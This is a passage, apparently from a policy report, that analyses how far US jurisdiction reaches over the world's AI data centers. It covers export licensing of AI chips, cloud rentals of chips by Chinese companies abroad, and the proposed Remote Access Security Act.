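0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

For AI data centers, they use 56% instead of 48% and get 80%. Both results depend on who runs the projects without a known operator. The 76% assumes that American companies run none of them. If American companies ran 75% of these projects by value, as they do where the operator is known, the total would be about 88%, and if they ran all of them, 93%. Counting China's hidden data centers would lower the total, since few of them are likely to have American operators. The title of Synergy's release refers to hyperscale data centers, the largest class,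 so the 54% may not hold for computing capacity as a whole.

Epoch AI's newer territorial figures allow a cruder but more current calculation for AI. They put 72% of the world's AI compute in the US, 10% in China and 18% in other countries. If American operators run none of the compute in China and 56% of the compute in other countries, the US could claim authority over the 72% at home and about 10% abroad, or 82% in total. The 56% still comes from the 2024 data, but even if it were badly wrong, the US could claim authority over at least 72% through territory alone.

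Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share excludes other American owners, such as SpaceX.

### The same cloud regions counted three ways

Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford used information that cloud providers show their customers, instead of press reports or investment figures. Providers divide their service into regions, each a group of connected data centers in one area. Customers choose a region when they rent, so providers have to show which chips each one offers. In October 2023 the researchers recorded this information for six large American and Chinese providers. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs.

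Hawkins and colleagues later repeated the exercise with nine providers, adding Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, including 132 with AI accelerators in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

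The breakdown of the 132 AI regions varies greatly depending on what one counts. The figures by provider come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The last column shows the home countries of the five companies that, according to Epoch AI, design the chips behind the large majority of AI compute.

| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run | Leading chip designers |
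|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |
| China | 22 | 39 | Huawei |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European providers) | None |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 | None |

The EU has 27 AI regions on its territory, slightly more than the United States. But European providers run only six AI regions worldwide, so American or Chinese companies must run at least 21 of those in the EU. By the same arithmetic, American companies run at least 61 AI regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies run at least 17 outside China. An EU law on data centers would apply to all 27 regions in the EU, but an American order to the providers could also affect most of them.

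China's position also depends on what is counted. It has about as many cloud regions on its territory as the United States, but Chinese providers run less than half as many regions as American ones, and China is far behind in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Singapore's position varies even more. In the 2023 census it had five regions with GPUs, more than any country except China and the United States, but all six providers were American or Chinese and all the chips the researchers tracked were Nvidia's. Singapore could inspect or close any of those sites, but it had no authority over the parent companies and no say in whether Nvidia could sell it replacement chips.

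American chips are more widespread in AI projects than American operators are. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU data. American companies operated projects worth 56% of AI investment, but they had some role, such as supplier, owner or funder, in projects worth 93%.

The census result depends partly on which providers were included. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only the US, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions within their borders that are run by their own companies. But all nine providers in the census come from those places, so an Indian or Korean cloud company could not have appeared in the data. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets.

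More seriously, the census counts a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with a hundred thousand. The US and China look almost equal by this count, at 26 regions to 22, but Epoch AI estimates their shares of actual compute at 72% and 10%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, how many chips the regions had, but none could or would give a number. Most expected American regions to have more chips of any given type. The types differed too. In 2023 the H100, then the best chip for training, was available in eight regions in the United States, one in the Netherlands and none in China.

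The OECD has since automated the method and applies it to availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The resulting map is finer but still doesn't show how much computing capacity each zone has, because it grades a zone by the best chip on offer there, even if there is only one. The counts also cover only public clouds, which rent to anyone, so they leave out private clusters such as Meta's.

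### Legal reach and control

These figures show where a government has a legal basis for making demands, but they are of little use in predicting whether anyone would obey. The shares also overlap because several governments can claim the same data center, so together they would add up to well over 100%.

US authority is also stronger over data centers at home than over those abroad. US officials can enforce their orders directly in Virginia, but in Malaysia they would have to work through the parent company. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would probably have to negotiate such claims with host countries. Most of the compute in the 76% or 82% total is under strong US authority, while the rest is under weaker, more contested authority.

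China's share of the world's computing capacity is much smaller than that of the United States, but its control over that share may be firmer. Chinese companies operate most of the data centers in China, and the state controls the land and electricity. The US government can stop the sale of new Nvidia chips to these companies but has no obvious legal means of switching off the chips already installed.

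None of the counts classifies capacity by who uses it, so capacity that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia does not count as Chinese. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Its list of record-breaking sites, for example, lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

Five companies, all headquartered in the United States, own most of the world's AI compute. This concentration makes American claims of jurisdiction easier to use than the percentages alone suggest. A rule on customer screening would need to bind only those companies, whereas a government seeking the same result through territorial jurisdiction would need the cooperation of dozens of host countries.

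## Export licences on AI chips and the data centers they go to

Most of the best AI chips are American designs, so the US government uses export licences to exert some control even over data centers abroad that no American company owns or runs. Before shipping certain chips, a company must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which may refuse or attach conditions. Since 2022, BIS has changed several times how much weight it gives a chip's location compared with its buyer's nationality.

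### Classifying a chip

Suppose the hypothetical data center in Malaysia orders H200s, a powerful Nvidia chip. The exporter first looks up the chip's code on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of items that may need a licence. AI chips for data centers have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the main regulation on these licences, distinguishes a stronger class of chips (3A090.a) from a weaker one (3A090.b).

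A chip's class depends mainly on its *total processing performance* (TPP), which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The stronger class starts at 4,800, less than a third of that. Chips with a lower TPP can also belong to it if their performance is high for their silicon area. Without that provision, a manufacturer could split one controlled chip into several uncontrolled ones.

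Multiplying by bit length makes it hard to get around the limit by changing the type of calculation. The H200 does about half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, but each counts twice as much, so the TPP is nearly the same. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS ignores that figure. If BIS used it, the H200's TPP would be about 31,700, well above the limit of 21,000 under which BIS now considers sales to China.

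Foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, may not know what a design is for. BIS tells them to presume that certain advanced chips belong to the stronger class unless evidence shows otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption when BIS has not approved the chip's designer. The options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

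### The foreign direct product rule

The code matters only if US export regulations cover the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes checking this the first step for any company, because a company whose goods and activities fall outside the regulations has no duties under them. The regulations cover everything in the United States and American goods abroad, but a chip that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan could go to Malaysia without entering the United States.

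The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over foreign-made AI chips under the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends its regulations to some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* compares the versions of the rule that apply to different goods and buyers. The version for AI chips covers an item only if it meets two tests, according to the text in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

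A chip with a controlled code meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology. Since nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, almost any AI chip qualifies. The destination test once covered a limited set of countries and buyers, but BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this scope.

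A chip can be subject to US export regulations without needing a licence. For most of 2026, H200s shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia were in that position. BIS already claimed authority over them, so it could require licences in November without first extending its jurisdiction.

The rule may even reach Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend AI chips in violation of US export controls, and that companies using them risked penalties. A Malaysian operator that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's would no longer depend on an American supplier, but in BIS's view it might still be breaking American law. BIS would find it harder to punish that operator, though, because the operator would no longer be buying the Nvidia chips that BIS could withhold.

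### Destination, parent company and review policy

Next, the exporter checks which of BIS's country groups the destination falls into. Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and D:1 covers those that raise broader national security concerns. Powerful AI chips need a licence for countries in any of these groups, apart from some close US partners. Since November 2026, they have also needed one for Malaysia and four other countries.

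The exporter must then find out where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of owners, has its headquarters. If they are in Macau or a D:5 country, a sale to anywhere outside the United States needs a licence. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese under this rule, although it would be Malaysian under the argument the European Community made in 1982.

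A foreign parent company can also help a buyer in China get a licence. Exporting high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, to anywhere in China requires one. As of June 2026, BIS's policy was to presume approval if the buyer belonged to a company from outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and to presume denial if the buyer was Chinese-owned.

Officials apply these presumptions last. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no default. If a sale of AI chips falls under several policies, the policy for China takes precedence, so a Chinese buyer gains nothing by ordering through a subsidiary in a country with a more lenient policy.

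### From China to the whole world and back

The first controls, in October 2022, required licences for AI chips going to China, but a Chinese company could still buy the same chips for a data center in Malaysia. They also covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections and sold those in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of chip connections and extended the licence requirement to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, partly because chips might pass through them to China. The rule also introduced a test based on where the buyer is headquartered. From November 2023, a Chinese company therefore needed a licence for chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company did not.

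Licensing each chip order separately burdens large data centers. In September 2024 BIS introduced a pre-approval scheme, the Data Center Validated End User program. An operator would open its ownership, customers and security to inspection, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a licence for each order. The scheme shifted the focus of review from the country to the site, so a well-guarded data center in Abu Dhabi could qualify even though the Emirates as a whole faced restrictions.

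The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's last major rule on chips, gave location more weight than earlier rules had. Commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, it required a licence to export powerful AI chips to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 close allies and denial for China and the rest of D:5. Most other countries would each get an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would refuse further applications once a country had used it up. The allowance equals about 50,000 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. That many chips would have filled about three of the 20-megawatt data centers that Pilz and Heim described, or a twentieth of the Abilene site in Texas. A country could double its allowance by giving the US government security assurances.

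The rule also controlled *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so BIS wanted to stop companies from sending the most advanced ones to poorly protected data centers abroad. The control exempted openly published models and closed models that took no more computation to train than the best published ones, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

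The best argument for country allowances was that they limited how many chips could be diverted if officials misjudged a buyer or smugglers set up a new front company. But the rule also offended friendly governments by leaving 17 of the EU's 27 members off the list of close allies, and the European Commission objected publicly. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, complaining that it reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with the control on model weights.

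In the meantime, the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for advanced chips into its new worldwide licence requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would not enforce. This caused a good deal of confusion about whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could now buy the chips freely. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, said that it could not, because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. A BIS spokesperson told Tolomia (2026), a reporter at Quartz, that the requirement had been in place since 2023.

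Some buyers had apparently thought otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese AI firms had used subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia to buy chips legally. One source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but a single source is thin evidence for such a large figure. BIS is probably right about the law, but it waited a year to clear up a doubt it had created. It also told genuine data center operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, so the guidance did more to stop new sales than to undo old ones.

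### H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already relaxed its policy toward China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, is within both limits. The newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

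The exporter must also meet a long list of conditions. The sales must not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. China's total purchases of a given model may not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must conduct tests in the United States on samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

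Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the revised policy came alongside higher US tariffs on chips that meet the same performance thresholds. Trump had said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but they have to be tested in the United States before going to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they enter the US. Guarding supplies for American customers treats compute as a strategic asset, though taking a share of sales to the main rival looks more like commerce.

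Under the policy, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. Chips in Shanghai are surely harder for the US to monitor or recover, so fear of losing control of them cannot explain the difference. BIS may treat the two cases differently because it can count direct sales to China against a cap, and because it worries that overseas subsidiaries will obtain more advanced chips. But it could have set a similar cap for sales to those subsidiaries.

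China can also refuse chips that the US has licensed for export. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted. Later that month, it reported that the Chinese government had approved a first batch.

### Malaysia and four other countries

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, rescinded the Diffusion Rule and took effect on 19 November. It created a separate control on data centers that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for powerful AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

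Buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States are exempt, on condition that someone reports the shipments. Morrison Foerster assigns this duty to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. For the site in Malaysia, the answer now depends on who buys the chips:

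| Buyer of H200s for a data center in Malaysia | Licence before 19 November 2026, in practice | Licence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a US cloud company | No | No, if the shipments are reported |
| Malaysian company | No | Yes |
| German company | No | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Yes |

The hypothetical operator belongs to a US cloud company, so it can keep buying H200s without a licence unless its Chinese tenant rents enough compute to trigger the separate control. If a Malaysian company bought the operator, the next order would need a licence, even if the building, staff and customers stayed the same. "Sovereign" ownership of the data center could therefore make it harder for Malaysia to get chips.

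The security argument for the exemption is reasonable. BIS can inspect an American parent's records and fine it, so the risk of diversion should be lower. But the exemption also gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over even an honest local competitor, which has to wait for a licence. A pre-approval scheme based on security, regardless of where the parent company is based, would have addressed the same risk. Whether or not BIS intended it, the exemption encourages these countries to host American operators, which would also increase the compute abroad that Washington can reach through American companies.

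### Licences with conditions in the Gulf

The exemption applies only in the five countries that BIS has just added. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in Country Group D:4, so even an American company needs a licence to equip a data center there. The US government can attach conditions to that licence on who runs the data center and who uses it.

In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, but the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centers and provide the cloud services. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful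 as their own, and to bring their national security rules closer to American ones.

American companies received licences first. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had permission to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to its data centers in the Emirates. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the most advanced Nvidia chips then on sale, if it met security and reporting requirements. Even at the B200's lower TPP, 35,000 chips would total 1.26 billion TPP, well over the 790 million the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country without special assurances.

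These terms give American officials more influence over how a foreign data center works day to day than simply approving or refusing a shipment would. They work best while the campus is still growing, because an operator that breaks them can lose its next delivery. BIS would have much less influence over a finished site whose owner was content with its existing chips. The Emirates also control the land and electricity, so they could take over the site regardless of the licence, though they would presumably get no more chips afterward.

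### The response of host governments

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the new licences. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI could be at risk. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially explained the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). He also wanted to know how the licences would work and what the rules meant for data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia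 seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by US companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he said Malaysia would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. The American condition covers chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November rule covers chips arriving at Malaysian data centers, so he did not endorse the new licences.

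Anwar's position amounts to the nationality principle, under which Washington may give orders to American companies in Malaysia but not to other countries' companies. The November rule does nearly the reverse, exempting American buyers and requiring licences for everyone else's purchases. However, his government has little room to resist. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and pointed to a $15 billion Google project.

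Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin, and companies must give 30 days' notice. These permits help against smuggling, but they do not restrict who uses a chip that stays in Malaysia. Singapore has kept more distance from the American rules. It said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account. It did prosecute three men for fraud under its own law, for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

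BIS now wants host governments to do more to stop evasion, and has warned that countries that tolerate it may face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia says it lacks the information to help. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Johari asked the United States on 1 December for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because his officials had no proper records of who the customers were.

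## Why renting chips through the cloud fell outside export controls

In the hypothetical Malaysian data center, the US cloud company takes delivery of the Nvidia chips, while its Chinese tenant only sends data in and gets results back. Until November 2026, US export rules covered the delivery of the chips but mostly did not cover the tenant's remote use of them. An AI developer in Shanghai could therefore pay by the hour to use a chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to it.

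Cloud rental fell outside export controls because of the law's wording. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's powers, lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items". Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that an item is a commodity, software or technology, and that remote use generally falls outside the rules unless it involves exporting one of these. When a customer rents a chip, the chip stays in the data center and the customer doesn't learn how to make one.

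### The advisory opinions

BIS first took a position in January 2009, after a company asked how its regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity is a service outside them, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It would need to consider the regulations only if it also sent the customer something they covered, such as unpublished software or technical manuals.

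BIS also considered who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. It decided that the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. The regulations define an exporter as someone in the United States, so the foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, and such downloads ordinarily had no exporter.

One part of the opinion does not fit AI well. Some computers had gone abroad under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS decided that this ban did not apply to a cloud that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. Today a Chinese AI company may reserve thousands of particular chips for years, so the provider knows which machines the company is using. The opinion's central argument, that the provider ships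 nothing, does not depend on whether the machines can be identified.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreigner who runs a program on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of software. Even a foreign government could use certain encryption programs this way without a licence. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export.

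The law firm also describes a 2011 opinion in which BIS concluded that cloud providers did not need "deemed export" licences for foreign IT workers who had access to customers' controlled data. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States normally counts as a deemed export to that person's home country. Burns (2011), writing on an export law blog, pointed out that the problem went well beyond the cloud, since foreign administrators may run the servers that carry ordinary internet traffic.

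Under a 2016 BIS rule, a company can store properly encrypted technology on most foreign servers without exporting it, but giving someone abroad the password is an export and could require a licence. BIS treated hardware differently, so a company did not need a licence to give someone abroad a password to 10,000 GPUs.

### Weapons, military intelligence and the guidance of May 2025

The 2009 opinion left an exception under section 744.6 of the regulations, which applies to the activities of American people and companies, including services that the other rules do not cover. These people and companies already needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS has since extended the requirement to services that support military intelligence.

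"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that never looks at its customers' work is unlikely to learn much about it. The company that requested the 2009 opinion had told BIS that providers could not see what customers were running.

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) applied these controls to AI training for companies headquartered in China, other D:5 countries or Macau. A supplier may need a licence to sell advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training. A provider may need one to start using chips it already has for such training, and an American may need one to support the training in other ways. In each case, the requirement depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

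Under that last condition, most commercial work would still not need a licence, such as renting chips to Alibaba to train a shopping assistant. However, the condition appears only in the statement's introductory sentence. The descriptions of the three activities mention only training for Chinese companies, so a cautious lawyer might have read the warning more broadly. BIS also told companies not to "self-blind", and said it might put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if they had broken no rule.

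The statement was guidance, not a regulation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that it could still have legal effects, because a company that had read the warning would find it harder to deny knowledge later. The statement did not mention running finished models for customers, which also takes a lot of compute.

The legality of past rentals is not completely settled. In its November 2026 remote access rule, BIS made claims about earlier deployments for Chinese customers that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Still, most lawyers and members of Congress had assumed that ordinary commercial renting was legal.

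### Chinese-owned data centers in the United States

Since 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary has needed a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips, but a subsidiary in Texas has not. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. The Texan subsidiary would need a licence to send the chips to China, but the parent's engineers could use them remotely from Beijing.

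There is little evidence that Chinese companies rented chips this way. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report by The Information that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, rented top Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United States. Anonymous sources said China Telecom had made similar arrangements with other providers. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

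### Chinese customers in other countries

The evidence from third countries is better, though most of it comes from journalists. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

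The biggest named deal is Tencent's. In a letter urging the Senate to act, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three other signatories cite a *Barron's* report that the company had secured 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tan gives the value as $1.2 billion and identifies the chips as B200s. At about 36,000 TPP each, they would total 540 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 34,000 H100s and about two-thirds of most countries' allowance under the Diffusion Rule. The letter also cites a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek, an AI company under US sanctions over human rights, accessed banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

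Tan also mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that "sought access" to restricted American technology through foreign clouds, though not all of them may have gotten it. Tencent's cluster is more serious than INF Tech's 2,300 chips, which are enough to adapt an existing frontier model but, in Tan's view, far too few to train a new one.

Estimates of the total are much less certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, based on Epoch AI's data. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the capacity American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's other customers lowers it to 9 million. That figure includes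 all the compute available for rent to anyone, so it hardly helps estimate how much Chinese companies use.

The lower figure comes from reported rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. A simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, produced a similar estimate of about 1 million. Press reports miss private deals, but they can also include capacity that a provider has promised but not yet built.

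King calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's compute by more than 60%. This implies that China already had about 1.1 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for chips that China made itself or bought legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000 (median). If those chips are included, renting would increase China's compute by only a little over a third.

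The estimates for smuggling and renting are almost the same size. Smugglers broke US law by moving chips into China, whereas rented chips stayed in data centers elsewhere, usually under ordinary commercial contracts. Some of these contracts last five to seven years, according to Tan. Renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could buy. King notes that licences reportedly cap H200 sales to China at 75,000 chips per customer and that Blackwell sales are prohibited, while cloud rentals of either had no cap.

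### The Megaspeed investigation

In 2024, US officials began investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had smuggled chips by diverting them in breach of export controls. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and became an Nvidia customer, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed an executive. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) says that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

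Megaspeed has denied breaking the law. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked". But on 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it was looking into its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore's police found no offense, but inquiries there continue.

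Sending Megaspeed's chips to China without a licence would have broken US law, but renting them to Chinese customers while the chips stayed where they were would probably have been legal. Inspectors can count the chips to check whether any are missing, but a count doesn't show who is using them.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American infrastructure as a service and its foreign resellers. Providers would have to verify customers' identities, monitor foreign users and report on them, according to *Cloud Services Compliance* by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues. The aim was to prevent foreign cyberattacks, so a Chinese company that passed the checks could still have rented the chips.

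Lennart Heim and colleagues made a broader case for using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that providers could secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. Their main technical claim is that providers can do much of this without reading customers' data. Providers already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and patterns of activity can help them distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model.

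This would give regulators a few large companies to deal with instead of thousands of AI developers. It would work less well against customers determined to hide. Tan warns that they can split training between clusters, rent through shell companies and disguise their location with virtual private networks. Foreign providers would also have to take part. Datasection is Japanese and Megaspeed is Singaporean, so a duty that covered only American providers would probably have missed both.

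ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for customer checks even if the government blocks nobody, because Washington otherwise cannot know how much compute China uses. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers have little reason to report a large customer they might then lose, so voluntary reporting would probably reveal less than compulsory checks.

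### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by amending the statute to add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can control. The House text, H.R. 2683, in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a different location than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but it does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases.

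The bill would require licences only if BIS wrote rules specifying which chips, customers and uses need them. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. During the debate, Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the argument for it: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

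The Senate version, S. 3519, is much narrower. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* sets out the bill's definitions.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items | Anything subject to the export regulations | Items on the Commerce Control List |
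| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| The German manufacturer in the Malaysian data center | BIS could require a licence | BIS could not |

Some supporters seem to have confused the House and Senate versions. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. That list is the Senate definition and was not in the text before the House.

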